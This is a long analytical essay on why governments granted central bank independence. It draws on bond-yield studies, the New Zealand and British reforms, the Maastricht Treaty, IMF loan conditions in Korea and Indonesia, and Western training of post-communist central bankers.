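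Politicians may still find the reward attractive because it lets them borrow and spend more, rather than save. Athanasopoulos and colleagues found that tighter limits on central bank lending also raised the ratio of public debt to GDP in developing countries, because governments could borrow more at lower cost. In the example, once all the debt is on the lower rate, the government could owe about $54 billion for the same interest bill it used to pay on $50 billion, and it could spend the extra $4 billion before the next election. Acemoglu and colleagues also found evidence that government spending tended to rise after successful reforms.

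### Whether the reward could compel

A saving of a third of 1 per cent of GDP is worth having, but governments forgo larger sums every year by keeping fuel subsidies or leaving taxes uncollected. The saving also arrives slowly, so a minister who may lose office within a year would weigh only $65 million of it against the votes an interest rate cut might bring. Advanced economies, where the World Bank study found no significant gain, were under even less pressure. British long-term bond yields did fall on the news of the 1997 reform, however, and American yields have moved with threats to the Federal Reserve.

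The pressure is much stronger for a government that lenders may refuse altogether. Yields measure the price of loans that investors did make, so studies of yields cannot show the value of regaining access to credit. Garriga's argument concerns governments close to being refused credit. A reform that looks optional to a country borrowing at 6 per cent may look unavoidable to one that has debts due next month and no buyers for its bonds. But such a government is usually also negotiating with the IMF, which makes it difficult to separate investors' influence from the IMF's.

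Competition could add to the pressure in a way that the average saving does not capture. Because Alter and colleagues adjust for changes that affect all countries in a given year, their estimate measures the benefit of raising the score relative to other countries, not the effect of all 40 raising their scores by 0.1 together. If lenders care only about each country's own risk of inflation, every government would keep its saving. But if lenders have a fixed sum to lend and prefer safer-looking borrowers, early reformers gain partly at the expense of the others, and their gains would shrink as the others caught up.

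Under the second assumption, governments could feel more pressure to reform even as the benefit of reforming declined. A government without an independent central bank looks ordinary when only five countries in its region have one, but if it is the last without one, lenders may ask what it is planning. By reforming, it would escape a penalty but gain no advantage over its neighbours. Levine and Mandilaras's model likewise implies that the advantage shrinks as others reform, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether the reward fell as more countries did so. The IMF estimate comes from a period when most of the spread of central bank independence was already over, and it suggests that some reward remained.

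### Cause, and what governments knew

As with lower inflation, cheaper borrowing after a reform might come from the conditions that prompted the reform. Governments sometimes reform after severe inflation, when yields are high and likely to fall anyway. A new finance minister may also cut the deficit, sign an agreement with the IMF and send a central bank bill to parliament in the same year.

Alter and colleagues tested the direction of influence by checking whether past changes in one variable helped to predict the other. Changes in independence helped to predict later yields, but yields did not help to predict later changes in independence. This is some evidence that high borrowing costs did not drive the reforms, but a new finance minister could still have caused both the reforms and the change in yields. Central bank reforms are also so rare that the test is unlikely to detect what leads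 to them.

The same result is a problem for the investor argument. If governments reform because lenders are charging them too much, high yields should predict reform, but the test found no sign of that. The pressure may have worked in the 1990s, before the IMF had much data on local-currency bonds. Or governments may respond more to lost investment and slow growth, as Garriga proposed, than to the yield on a particular bond. Both replies are reasonable, but they leave the best evidence on borrowing costs and the best evidence on why governments reform coming from different periods.

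The governments of the 1990s could not have consulted any of these estimates. Bodea and Hicks published in 2015, and the World Bank, IMF and bond-coupon studies date from 2025 and 2026. Finance ministers then had inflation statistics from rich countries, the advice of economists and whatever bankers told them. They expected a reward that no one had measured. Later research suggests that they were probably right to expect some reward in developing countries, but it can't show that this expectation moved them. What officials said and did at the time is better evidence of their motives. Garriga's dissertation includes case histories of Argentina, which rewrote its central bank law in 1992, and Brazil, another heavy borrower. Brazil did not write its central bank's independence into law until 2021, and it sold a great many bonds to foreigners in the meantime.

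## Why New Zealand and Britain chose independence

New Zealand passed its central bank law in 1989 and Britain announced its reform in 1997. No lender or treaty required either reform, and Britain had negotiated the right to stay out of the euro, so the two governments' stated reasons carry more weight than those of a government under outside pressure. King's doctoral thesis, *Distributional Politics and Central Bank Independence* (2001), draws on parliamentary debates, memoirs, and letters and interviews in which many of the people involved explained what they had done.

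### Keeping politicians away from interest rates in New Zealand

Sir Robert Muldoon was both prime minister and finance minister of New Zealand from 1975 to 1984. Roger Douglas, his Labour successor as finance minister, told Parliament that Muldoon had given the Reserve Bank daily instructions and had created "a phoney boom" before each three-yearly election. Douglas was attacking an opponent, but the inflation record was bad, with prices rising almost sixfold between 1974 and 1988.

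Labour came to power during a currency crisis, and Douglas began to deregulate the economy. In mid-1986 he asked officials at the Reserve Bank and the Treasury how to reduce politicians' involvement in monetary policy. Don Brash, who became the bank's governor in 1988, described the task as "Muldoon-proofing monetary policy".

The officials then spent about a year arguing over how to hold an independent bank to account. The Treasury was reorganising the whole public sector and wanted each agency to answer for its outputs, the things it produced and controlled. Treasury officials objected to judging the bank by inflation, because inflation is an outcome that also depends on oil prices and wage deals. They looked for a measure the bank controlled, and even suggested splitting the bank into two departments so that the number of banknotes it issued could be that measure.

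Peter Neilson, the associate finance minister supervising the project, chose an inflation target instead. But he and Douglas agreed with the Treasury that the governor alone should be responsible for interest rates, because it is easier to sack one person than a board. Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics, whom the Reserve Bank had invited to criticise its plans, suggested tying the governor's salary to inflation. Officials rejected this as politically impossible, but Walsh later used the idea in his theory of central bank contracts.

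Economic theory seems to have influenced the content of the law more than the decision to write it. Arthur Grimes, a Reserve Bank economist, wrote a seven-page memorandum on time inconsistency in early 1987, some months after Douglas had asked for proposals. It discussed at length how a government could build a reputation but did not mention central bank independence. Officials arrived at the idea of a single objective in a seminar on the same theory, where they concluded that nobody would believe one institution's promises on both inflation and employment. According to King, Reserve Bank officials still disagreed in 2001 about whether this theory or the Treasury's ideas about accountability had mattered more.

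The government had a credibility problem. In March 1987 New Zealanders expected inflation of 14.1 per cent over the coming year, and it was 7.4 per cent. A year later they expected 10 per cent and got 4.1. This is the harmful case in the credibility model, where people set wages for higher inflation than they get. According to Brash's *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation*, Douglas worried in March 1988 that the public would expect the bank to relax and settle for inflation of 5 to 7 per cent.

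Douglas responded by announcing on television that inflation would go much lower. According to a history quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How New Zealand invented inflation targeting* (2025), the Reserve Bank then added a percentage point to the top of Douglas's range to allow for errors in measuring prices, making it 0 to 2 per cent. Michael Reddell, who ran the bank's monetary policy unit, said they settled on this range "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off".

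### The 1989 Act

According to LSE's *Transparent Monetary Policy*, the Reserve Bank's old law had directed it to pursue production, trade, full employment and stable prices together. The new law made price stability the only objective of monetary policy. The finance minister and the governor had to agree on a specific target and publish it. Their first agreement, signed in March 1990, required inflation of 0 to 2 per cent by 1992. The government could override the objective only through an Order in Council, a formal order by ministers.

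In a budget speech quoted in *Legislating for independence*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, Te Ara, Douglas promised that no politician could manipulate the bank "without facing the full force of public scrutiny". He did not claim that the law would make interference impossible. New Zealand has a single legislative chamber, so a later government could have repealed the Act quickly. The law protected the bank by making interference visible.

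Outside Parliament, unions, manufacturers and nearly all of the country's academic economists opposed the bill, partly because unemployment was approaching 10 per cent. Farmers, banks and a group of large companies supported it. Ruth Richardson, finance spokesperson for the opposition National Party, persuaded her colleagues to back it, although Muldoon, their former leader, called it foolish. The bill passed in December 1989 without a vote against. National's support suggests that Douglas's account of the Muldoon years was more than party rhetoric.

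Later governments changed the bank's instructions several times. National, which won the 1990 election, postponed the deadline for the target to December 1993. The agreement of December 1999, reprinted in Scoop's *Policy Targets Agreement*, described stable prices as the best way for monetary policy to contribute to growth and employment. A 2018 speech from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand described a move to a dual mandate covering prices and employment, and to a formal committee. A new government removed the employment goal at the end of 2023.

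### Whether New Zealand was trying to impress investors

King concludes that New Zealand did not make its central bank independent to reassure foreign investors. By the time the bill reached Parliament, government debt was falling as a share of GDP and the New Zealand dollar had been rising for several years. Brash and Roderick Deane, a former deputy governor, both said that foreign investors were not the main audience. Deane said the purpose was to keep inflation low so that the country could compete and grow.

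King's argument about timing is weaker than the testimony. Douglas commissioned the work in mid-1986, the year the gap between New Zealand and US interest rates peaked at almost nine percentage points. The gap had been half a point before the 1984 devaluation and was still more than four points in 1988. Investors were therefore applying heavy pressure when the project began, even if nobody mentioned them when it ended. The high rates may also have reflected the same expectations of inflation that worried Douglas at home, in which case the same reform was needed to reassure both wage bargainers and lenders.

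Labour was also trailing in the polls after the stock market crash of October 1987, so it had a reason to constrain its successor. But Douglas had started the project more than a year before the crash, and the party that succeeded Labour voted for the constraint. King thinks Douglas acted mainly out of conviction.

### Britain says no three times

Two Conservative chancellors of the exchequer (finance ministers) proposed making the Bank of England independent, but their prime ministers refused. Nigel Lawson gave Margaret Thatcher a detailed plan in 1988 that he had kept secret from the Bank. She thought adopting it would look like "an admission of a failure of resolve" on inflation. She also distrusted the Bank's senior staff and wanted to protect mortgage holders from higher interest rates.

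In October 1990 Britain joined the exchange-rate mechanism, under which European governments promised to keep their currencies within set limits against one another. Speculators forced the pound out in September 1992. Norman Lamont, then chancellor, asked John Major that month and again in November to make the Bank of England independent. Major refused because it would annoy the Eurosceptics in his party, who associated independent central banks with the euro. Lamont instead adopted an inflation target and had the Bank publish a quarterly report on inflation.

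A panel of bankers and economists chaired by Lord Roll recommended independence in 1993, as did a committee of MPs, and both looked to New Zealand as a model. A bill based on the MPs' report failed in early 1994 because the government did not support it. But Kenneth Clarke, Lamont's successor, agreed to publish the minutes of his monthly meetings with the Bank's governor, Eddie George.

For the next three years, Britain had something close to a trial of expert advice without delegation. The governor recommended an interest rate, the chancellor decided, and the public could later read whether they had agreed. Clarke still resisted increases before the 1997 election. About 1.7 million homeowners owed more on their mortgages than their houses were worth, and he wanted their votes. Publication damaged his credibility, according to King, but did not make him follow the advice.

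### Labour's plan

Ed Balls, a journalist at the *Financial Times*, published a pamphlet called *Euro-Monetarism* in December 1992, three months after the pound's exit. He proposed an independent Bank of England with a mandate for price stability, an escape clause for the government and a separate agency to supervise banks. He argued that a Labour government had little to gain and much to lose from setting interest rates itself, since investors would suspect it of planning to inflate. Balls became an adviser to Gordon Brown, Labour's shadow chancellor, in 1994.

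Labour did not promise full independence before the election. Tony Blair, the party's leader, said in 1995 that a Labour government would reform the Bank and then watch its record before giving it more responsibility. Brown originally planned a committee that would advise the chancellor. He changed his mind shortly before the election, after meeting Alan Greenspan, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, in February 1997. Balls had told him that outside pressure would eventually force the change, so he might as well take the credit.

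Labour won on 1 May 1997. Brown told George of the plan on Monday 5 May and announced it the next day, four days after taking office. He wanted to replace a "personalised system of decision-making", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor announces new framework for Monetary Policy* (1997). The new arrangements took effect at once, although Parliament did not pass the law until 1998.

The table compares the British design, as described in the Bank of England's *Changes at the BoE* (1997), with New Zealand's.

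| Feature | New Zealand, 1989 Act | Britain, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | Finance minister and governor, by published agreement | Chancellor alone |
| First target | 0–2% by 1992 | 2.5% |
| Who sets interest rates | Governor | Nine-member committee, by majority vote |
| If inflation misses the target | Governor is personally answerable | Governor writes an open letter to the chancellor |
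| Override | Ministers may substitute another objective by formal order | In extreme economic circumstances, ministers may instruct the Bank for a limited period, with Parliament's approval |

Brown's rules required the governor to write a letter if inflation was more than one point above or below 2.5 per cent, explaining why, how long the miss would last and what the Bank was doing about it. The previous target, "2.5% or less", set no lower limit. The new one treated a shortfall as seriously as an overshoot, so Brown was not appointing a conservative banker of Rogoff's kind.

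The government also kept a good deal of influence. It appointed the governor and his two deputies, and the chancellor chose four more of the nine committee members for renewable three-year terms. The Bank lost responsibility for supervising banks and managing government debt. Chetun Patel's doctoral thesis, summarised in The Strand Group's *The road to 1997*, concludes that the reform strengthened the Treasury. According to minutes in the Bank of England archive, George told the Bank's governing body that he was content for the government to choose the target and the Bank to meet it, because the choice was a political responsibility and meeting the target was a technical one.

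### The bond market's response

Britain sells two kinds of government bond, or gilt. Payments on an ordinary gilt are fixed, while those on an index-linked gilt rise with retail prices. The difference between their yields is roughly the inflation investors expect. Spiegel (1997), in *British Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, used three pairs of gilts to measure the effect of Brown's announcement.

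| Gilts maturing in | Fall in expected inflation by 6 May (percentage points) | Fall over two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 2006 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 2016 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

For the longest gilts, expected inflation fell from 3.85 per cent a year to 3.51. At the old rate, £100 repaid in 2016 would have bought as much as £49 did in 1997, and at the new rate about £52. Real interest rates hardly moved, so the yield on ordinary long-term gilts must have fallen by roughly a third of a percentage point, about ten times a typical move in the previous 120 days. The longest gilts moved most, which suggests investors expected the reform to outlast Brown.

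The one-day figures are more reliable than the two-week ones, because the two-week window, from 28 April to 13 May, includes the election. The one-day comparison starts on 2 May, when investors already knew who had won. Spiegel calls the announcement a natural experiment, because the public's attitude to inflation was unlikely to have changed on 6 May. Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point that day, though the market had expected at least that much.

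The one-day fall may understate the effect, because investors had partly foreseen the reform. King reports that Gavyn Davies, a Goldman Sachs economist who advised Labour, had outlined the whole strategy in the *Financial Times* a month earlier. But some of the fall may have been relief that a Labour chancellor was being generally cautious. Investors were also not fully convinced, since they still expected inflation about a percentage point above the government's target, although their expectations and the target were based on slightly different price indices.

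### Three explanations for Britain

Labour wanted credibility with investors because sterling crises had damaged its governments in 1947, 1967 and 1976. It was trying to reassure the City of London and currency traders more than foreign lenders, who held British government debt worth only about 8 per cent of GDP. The bond market's response shows that making the Bank of England independent gave Labour credibility, but the Conservatives needed it just as much after sterling left the Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992 and chose not to grant independence.

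King's own explanation gives a large role to an epistemic community, a network of specialists who agree on what a problem is and how to solve it, and whom politicians accept as experts. A later article, *Epistemic Communities and the Diffusion of Ideas*, applies this argument only to Britain. It argues that monetary experts convinced Brown that independence would serve Labour's electoral goals, while the Conservatives preferred to use interest rates to win votes.

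The thesis tests this against nine debates in four countries, only two of which ended in reform.

| Debate | Need to reassure investors | Experts pressing for reform | Lobbying by interest groups | Electoral gain | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand 1988–90 | mixed | yes, agreed | yes | no | yes |
| Canada 1991–92 | yes | yes, divided | yes | no | no |
| Canada 1993–94 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
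| Australia 1989 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Australia 1991–93 | yes | yes, divided | yes | no | no |
| Australia 1996 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Britain 1988–89 | no | no | no | no | no |
| Britain 1992–94 | yes | yes, agreed | yes | no | no |
| Britain 1997–98 | yes | yes, agreed | no | yes | yes |

Governments needed to reassure investors in six of the debates, but only one of those led to reform. Experts agreed in three debates, and two of those led to reform. King concludes from the exception, Britain in 1992–94, that expert agreement is not enough unless a powerful politician also has a reason to act.

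The expert column is less reliable than it looks because King defines experts inconsistently. He counts New Zealand's experts as agreed because he includes only the officials and advisers who worked on the bill, but nearly all the country's academic economists opposed it. In Canada and Australia, he treats disagreement among academics as a lack of consensus. By that standard, New Zealand's experts were divided and the reform passed anyway. Experts do seem to have determined the content of the British law. Balls named the Roll report and the paper by Debelle and Fischer among his influences, and the final design closely resembles his pamphlet.

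The third possible motive is avoiding blame for interest rate rises. About 79 per cent of British mortgages had variable rates, compared with 5 per cent in Germany, so voters felt a rise almost at once. Clarke had held rates down before the election, and his successor was bound to raise them. The San Francisco Fed counted four increases in the four months after the election, and Brown announced the first himself. Geoffrey Robinson, a member of Brown's team, recalled that Brown agreed with Greenspan that raising rates was unpopular and best left to the central bank.

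Blame avoidance helps to explain why Brown acted in his first week as chancellor, though Labour had been moving towards the reform since 1993. Balls denied that Brown was looking for a scapegoat, since voters would hold a chancellor responsible for a bad economy whoever set interest rates. That argument is sensible, but few politicians would admit to the motive. Brown expected to raise rates, while the Conservatives had expected to hold them down and take the credit. This difference helps to explain why the Conservatives kept control of rates even though they faced the same angry homeowners, which otherwise seems a stronger objection than Balls's.

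These explanations would leave different evidence. If Brown's team mainly wanted to impress investors, their drafts from early 1997 should compare options by their likely effect on gilts and sterling. If they wanted to avoid blame, the drafts should discuss mortgage payers and the timing of rate rises, and polls after 1997 should show voters blaming the Bank more and the chancellor less. If the experts were decisive, Brown should have changed his mind on hearing their arguments while his political interests stayed the same. Evidence of this is hard to find because Balls presented the economic and political cases together.

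The design also gives some evidence that credibility was not Brown's only aim. A government concerned only with credibility would have made the law hard to reverse and given up the power to choose the inflation target, but Brown kept that power and an override. The governor must explain a missed target in an open letter, which would suit a chancellor who wanted to avoid blame, but also one who simply wanted an accountable central bank.

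### What two cases can and cannot show

Regressions on reform dates miss much of this history. A dataset of statutes dates Britain's reform to 1998, but the new committee was already setting interest rates in June 1997. It matches New Zealand's reform to conditions around 1989, although Douglas commissioned it in 1986. It also records the three British refusals as years when nothing happened, but they are some of the best evidence about what a reform needs. Case histories can also show which options officials considered and dropped, such as Goodhart's idea about the governor's salary.

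These accounts are limited by what people remember and are willing to admit. Many of King's letters date from 2001, twelve years after the New Zealand law. Brash once remarked that "history can be surprisingly confusing, even for those who were there", a line repeated in the 2018 Reserve Bank speech. Speeches made at the time don't depend on memory, but the speakers may have been seeking party advantage.

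New Zealand and Britain are also not independent cases. Balls and Brown studied the New Zealand law and met Brash. Goodhart advised the Reserve Bank in 1987 and sat on the first British interest rate committee ten years later. Mervyn King was also on that committee, and both men had influenced Grimes at the London School of Economics. The statistical studies of diffusion could only infer such personal connections from trade and geography. These connections support the idea that experts carried the reform from one country to the other, but they don't show that a government without them would have done the same.

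Both countries had a disciplined governing party that could pass almost any bill. Michael King chose countries with similar institutions for his thesis so that he could rule out institutional differences as causes, which limits how far his findings apply elsewhere. Few politicians were able to block a repeal, so the two laws could easily have been reversed. They have lasted because the main parties came to agree on them, and Britain's Conservatives accepted the new arrangements before the next election. Politicians in most of the other countries that reformed in the 1990s had less choice, because they also had to satisfy a lender or a union they hoped to join.

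## How the euro treaty, IMF loans and training spread independence

Britain and Denmark were the only European Union members exempt from adopting the euro. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in February 1992, required the others to free their central banks from government control before they could adopt it.

### Germany's price for giving up the mark

The treaty's drafters took the Bundesbank as their model. Its independence dated from 1948, when the occupying powers founded a central bank for the western zones and barred it from taking instructions from German politicians. West Germany's parliament kept that rule when it created the Bundesbank in 1957. By the 1980s the mark was the strongest currency in the exchange-rate mechanism. When the Bundesbank raised its interest rate, the French and Italian central banks usually had to raise theirs too or let their currencies fall.

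The French and Italian governments were already following the Bundesbank's decisions, and they wanted a common currency partly to gain a say in monetary policy. German leaders would give up the mark only if the new European Central Bank was at least as independent as the Bundesbank. French ministers asked for an "economic government" of finance ministers as a counterweight but got little. Central bankers, who stood to gain power from independence, wrote most of the detail. National central bank governors made up most of the committee that Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, chaired in 1988 and 1989, and the governors went on to draft the new bank's statute.

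Article 107 of the treaty forbade the ECB, the national central banks and their officials to "seek or take instructions" from any government. Governors' terms had to last at least five years. A government could dismiss a governor only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and the governor could appeal to the European Court of Justice. The treaty also banned central banks from lending to governments or buying bonds directly from them. Member states had until the ECB opened in mid-1998 to bring their laws into line.

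| Country | When the law changed | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| France | August and December 1993 | A nine-member council took over interest rates from the government |
| Spain | June 1994 | The Bank of Spain gained control of monetary policy, with price stability as its main goal |
| Italy | 1992, 1993 and 1998 | The governor could set the official rate without the treasury (1992); the treasury lost its overdraft at the bank (1993); a decree completed the changes the treaty required (1998) |
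| Germany | December 1997 | The government lost its right to delay Bundesbank decisions for up to two weeks |

France needed two laws because its constitution makes the government responsible for national policy. In August 1993 the Constitutional Council struck out the ban on instructions because the treaty that would justify it was not yet in force. The treaty took effect in November, and parliament passed the ban again in December. This is strong evidence that the reform depended on an outside commitment. Italy's case is more mixed, because the Bank of Italy stopped guaranteeing to buy the treasury's unsold bonds in 1981, long before the treaty was drafted.

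A country that refused to reform would have stayed out of the euro, and for some governments that would have been very expensive. In early 1995 Italy paid over five percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years, and by 1998 the gap was less than half a point. Italy's public debt was about 120 per cent of GDP, so five points on all of it would eventually cost about 6 per cent of GDP a year. By comparison, the estimated saving from an ordinary central bank reform in a developing country was about a third of 1 per cent. Most of Italy's extra interest compensated lenders for the risk that the lira would fall. To remove that risk, Italy had to cut its budget deficit as well as amend its central bank law, though the law was a small demand compared with the deficit cuts.

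The treaty's condition put little pressure on Sweden because its government had already decided not to join the euro with the first group. Sweden had no exemption, but it lost nothing when its central bank law failed the treaty's test in 1998. It made the bank independent anyway, from January 1999.

French governments also gave up less than the change in the law suggests. While the franc was tied to the mark, the Bank of France's new council was independent of the government but still had to follow the Bundesbank. The reform mattered more after January 1999, when the ECB began setting interest rates for eleven countries. A finance minister who wanted a rate cut could no longer get one from the national governor, who now had one vote among seventeen. McCallum had objected that a government could always take back control of its central bank. In the euro area, it would need every other member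 to agree to a new treaty.

Governments kept their influence over appointments. The treaty gives the ECB's president a single eight-year term, but in May 1998 France accepted the Dutch candidate, Wim Duisenberg, only after he said he did not expect to serve the full term. He left in 2003, and the Frenchman Jean-Claude Trichet replaced him.

Competition played some part, because governments in southern Europe feared that investors would think badly of any country left out of the first group to adopt the euro. But they competed mainly over budget deficits, since Italy and Spain had both begun to change their central bank laws by 1994. The laws came from one negotiation, in which Germany had something the others wanted. Romelli's finding that monetary union was the main influence on reform in rich countries therefore rests on counting the results of a single bargain many times.

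### Korea's reform in four weeks

A government that borrows from the IMF sets out its promises in a letter of intent, and the IMF pays in instalments as it reviews progress. For most of its history, the IMF asked borrowers to limit credit and protect their reserves. In the 1990s it also began asking them to rewrite their central bank laws.

In late 1997 foreign banks stopped renewing their loans to Korean banks, and Korea had almost run out of dollar reserves. On 3 December the finance minister, Lim Chang-yuel, and the governor of the Bank of Korea, Lee Kyung-shick, signed a letter of intent for a rescue that Reuters put at $55 billion, including $21 billion from the IMF. According to *IMF Approves Three-Year Stand-By Credit to Support Korea's Economic, Financial Program*, Korea would get $5.6 billion of the IMF money at once and the rest after reviews. If Korea had refused, it would probably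 have defaulted within weeks. The IMF also asked the leading candidates in that month's presidential election to support the programme, so that voters could not reject it by changing the government.

The IMF's programme for Korea covered failing banks, import rules and foreign ownership of Korean shares. It also included early legislation to make the Bank of Korea independent, with "price stability as its overriding mandate", in the words of the IMF's press release. But inflation had fallen to about 4 per cent that year and the budget was sound, so on the credibility argument Korea had no urgent need for a new central bank law.

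The bill already existed. Cargill (2001), in *Central Bank Independence in Korea*, traces it to a presidential commission that reported in spring 1997. Korea had just joined the OECD, and one aim was to give the country a central bank like those of other members. The finance ministry took up this proposal and largely ignored the commission's warnings about bad loans. Cargill suspects that the ministry wanted to take bank supervision away from the Bank of Korea, partly so that the public would blame the Bank for the condition of the banks. The Bank and its trade union fought to keep the supervisory jobs and defeated the bill. Governor Lee had opposed the bill, but he then signed the letter that promised it.

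The National Assembly passed the revised act before the end of December, and it took effect on 1 April 1998.

| | Old act | Revised act |
|---|---|---|
| Who chaired the policy board | The finance minister | The governor |
| The ministry's place on the board | The minister was a member | The ministry recommends one of seven members, and the vice minister may attend and speak |
| If the minister objects to a decision | The president decides if two-thirds of the board insist on it | The president decides if five members insist on it, and the minister must announce the objection publicly |
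| Objective | Stable money, and economic progress through a sound banking system | Price stability, with a yearly inflation target set in consultation with the government |

Cargill scored both versions on the Cukierman index and found that the total rose only from 0.27 to 0.33. The limits on lending to the government contributed 0.06 of a possible 0.50 both before and after the reform. Even the rise in the total may be overstated, because he assumed that the Bank and the government have equal influence over the inflation target. Japan, which had no IMF loan, raised its score from 0.17 to 0.38 with a law passed the same year.

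Practice seems to have changed less than the law. Cargill cites a January 2001 IMF report that concluded the Bank still depended on the finance ministry. Seliger (2001), in *Central Bank independence in Korea*, a message to a mailing list of Korea specialists, described numerous press reports of government pressure and of joint decisions in informal committees. Newspapers have little reason to report the absence of pressure, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the IMF's conclusion. Inflation fell to between 2 and 3 per cent, but Korea had already reduced it from an average of 17 per cent in the 1970s to about 5 per cent under the old law.

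### Indonesia's slower one

Indonesia asked for IMF help in the same crisis. Its central bank governor, Soedradjad Djiwandono, later wrote that "the original purpose of acquiring IMF support was to restore market confidence". The IMF's June 1998 policy table lists autonomy for the central bank, Bank Indonesia, as a commitment for February 1998 and records that the president had issued a decree. President Suharto dismissed Djiwandono in February 1998.

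The same table gave the government until 30 September to send parliament a law that would make the autonomy permanent. Suharto had resigned in May, and the new government missed the date. In October it told the IMF that international advisers had been consulted at length and said, "We expect to submit the draft law by mid-November 1998." As of March 1999, the IMF's timetable called for parliament to pass the law that month, but this was not one of the programme's formal benchmarks. The law, which came in May 1999, was much more ambitious than Korea's and declared the central bank independent of the government.

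Indonesia had a better reason than Korea to want a central bank independence law, because its prices had risen by more than half in 1998, and it needed the IMF's money as badly. But it took longer to pass one. Korea's politicians had a finished bill and a disciplined government, while Indonesia's had to draft a bill during the collapse of a dictatorship. An outside lender could set the subject and the deadline, but the speed and strength of the law still depended on domestic politics.

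The IMF remained interested in the law after it passed. In 2001 Indonesia's government proposed an amendment that would let it dismiss the central bank's governor, but postponed the amendment as part of a new agreement with the IMF, according to a news report carried by APSN (2001). Governments that have repaid their loans do not face this pressure.

### What the IMF's conditions achieved on average

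Two countries are too few to tell whether such conditions usually work. Romelli found only a small effect of IMF loans, but treated all loans alike. Kern, Reinsberg and Rau-Goehring (2020), in *The role of IMF conditionality for central bank independence*, looked at what each loan required. They searched the text of the IMF's loan conditions for words about central banks, checked the matches by hand and sorted them into the four groups of the Cukierman index. They found hardly any conditions about central banks in the late 1970s and almost 30 in the mid-1990s, when more than a quarter of programmes included at least one.

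Kern and colleagues then studied changes in legal independence in 124 countries from 1980 to 2012, on a scale from 0 to 100. Countries without an IMF programme gained 0.70 points a year on average. Being in a programme added 0.14, which could easily be chance. Countries whose programmes included a condition about the central bank gained 1.56 points more than those whose programmes did not. When they controlled for income, inflation, debt, democracy and other influences, the difference was up to 2.5 points. It appeared with a delay, as expected when parliaments have to pass a law.

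An effect of 2.5 points equals what an ordinary country gained in three and a half years, but it is less than half the rise Cargill calculated for Korea. If a typical reform is worth 10 points, about one IMF condition in four led to a reform that would not otherwise have happened. The IMF therefore had influence where it asked for independence, but most governments it asked either would have reformed anyway or did little.

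A government in a severe crisis might both accept harsh loan conditions and rewrite its central bank law for its own reasons. To separate the IMF's influence from the government's own motives, Kern and colleagues used the total number of conditions in a loan to predict whether it would include one about the central bank. They assumed that a longer list reflects the IMF's stronger bargaining position, and that its length affects the central bank law only by making such a condition more likely. This raised the estimate to at least 3.5 points. The second assumption is doubtful. A government that has accepted fifty conditions is probably in a worse crisis than one that has accepted ten, and its loan may also bring foreign advisers who help draft a central bank law that nobody formally required.

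The effect appeared only in countries where many politicians or parties could block a change. Kern and colleagues take this as support for their view that the IMF helps one side prevail when domestic groups are divided, as it did in Korea. This evidence suggests that the IMF often strengthened one side of an existing dispute. The Korean government could fairly be described as coerced, although its finance ministry had asked for the law that was passed.

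The IMF had its own reasons to want independent central banks. It usually pays its loans to the central bank, and a minister who controls the bank can divert the money. According to Kern and colleagues, Jordan's central bank financed almost 60 per cent of the government's budget in the run-up to the country's 1989 crisis. An independent bank can also be an ally. In Romania it cut off cheap credit to state-owned banks and urged the government to spend less, while the government took the blame for the austerity. In *Transforming 'sympathetic interlocutors' into veto players*, Reinsberg, Kern and Rau-Goehring (2021) develop the idea that an international organisation can gain leverage in this way, by combining pressure on a government with persuasion of its officials.

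Some evidence suggests that the conditions changed how governments behaved as well as their laws. In a research summary for the London School of Economics, Reinsberg and colleagues report that political pressure on monetary policy eased after programmes that required central bank independence. Korea may therefore have been unusual, or its ministry may have learned to apply pressure in ways that a cross-country measure does not detect.

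Competition between states explains less here than it might seem to. Korea changed its central bank law in December 1997 because it needed dollars and the IMF's standard loan terms included such a law, not because a rival had just changed its own. Competition for capital may still have mattered indirectly, since investors' flight gave the IMF its leverage. Kern and colleagues found that the IMF's conditions worked in countries open to foreign capital and not in closed ones, but this result disappeared when they added more control variables.

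### Teaching the central bankers

Under communism, central banks supplied credit to state enterprises as the economic plan required, and their staff had never set interest rates for a market economy. Yet by the mid-to-late 1990s every country that had emerged from the Soviet bloc had given its central bank significant independence, as Rachel Epstein notes in a review of Juliet Johnson's *Priests of Prosperity* (2016). These included countries as different as the Czech Republic, a democracy about to apply for EU membership, and Kyrgyzstan, a poor, remote republic with few foreign investors to impress.

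Johnson, a political scientist at McGill University, studied why post-communist central banks converged. She conducted more than 160 interviews in 17 countries over 15 years, according to Russia Matters' *Priests of Prosperity* (2017). In an earlier working paper on 19 post-communist countries, she attributes the convergence mainly to an intensive campaign of training and technical help by central bankers in Western Europe and North America.

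Western central banks ran courses for their new colleagues, and the Bank of England opened a centre for these courses in 1990. The IMF and other organisations set up the Joint Vienna Institute in 1992 to train officials from the region. Advisers worked inside the new central banks, helped to build payment systems and statistics departments, and supplied model laws that parliaments could adapt. Officials who had met on the courses kept meeting at international conferences. The jury that gave the book a Canadian Political Science Association prize in 2017 described the result as socialising a new generation of officials into Western ideas about what a central bank is for.

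The training worked without threats, since an official who declined a course in Vienna lost useful knowledge and contacts but put no loan at risk. Central banks were also unusually easy to change, because each has a few hundred or a few thousand staff in one hierarchy, and most politicians in a new state knew too little about monetary policy to dispute what the trainers taught. A citation for ASEEES's *Ed A Hewett Book Prize* contrasts the central bankers' success with the efforts of the IMF and others, which fell short.

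The Russian case suggests that ideas mattered as well as the law. In 1992, Gerashchenko's central bank already answered to parliament rather than to ministers. He used this considerable independence to issue money to Russian state enterprises, which Western central bankers thought independence would prevent. Training changed what central bankers wanted to do with their independence, a change that indexes based on statutes don't measure. Officials might come to rely on AI advice in a similar way, through habit and professional example.

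Training is still difficult to separate from the other two influences. Poland and Hungary also hoped to join the EU. Kyrgyzstan had no such prospect, which makes it a better test, but the IMF lent it money and helped it launch its own currency in 1993. Johnson's interviews can show that officials thought their training was important, although people who owe their careers to a programme may overrate it. The speed of the change across such different countries is better evidence for her argument. It fits imitation of respected peers much better than competition with neighbours for bond investors, since Kyrgyzstan had no such investors.

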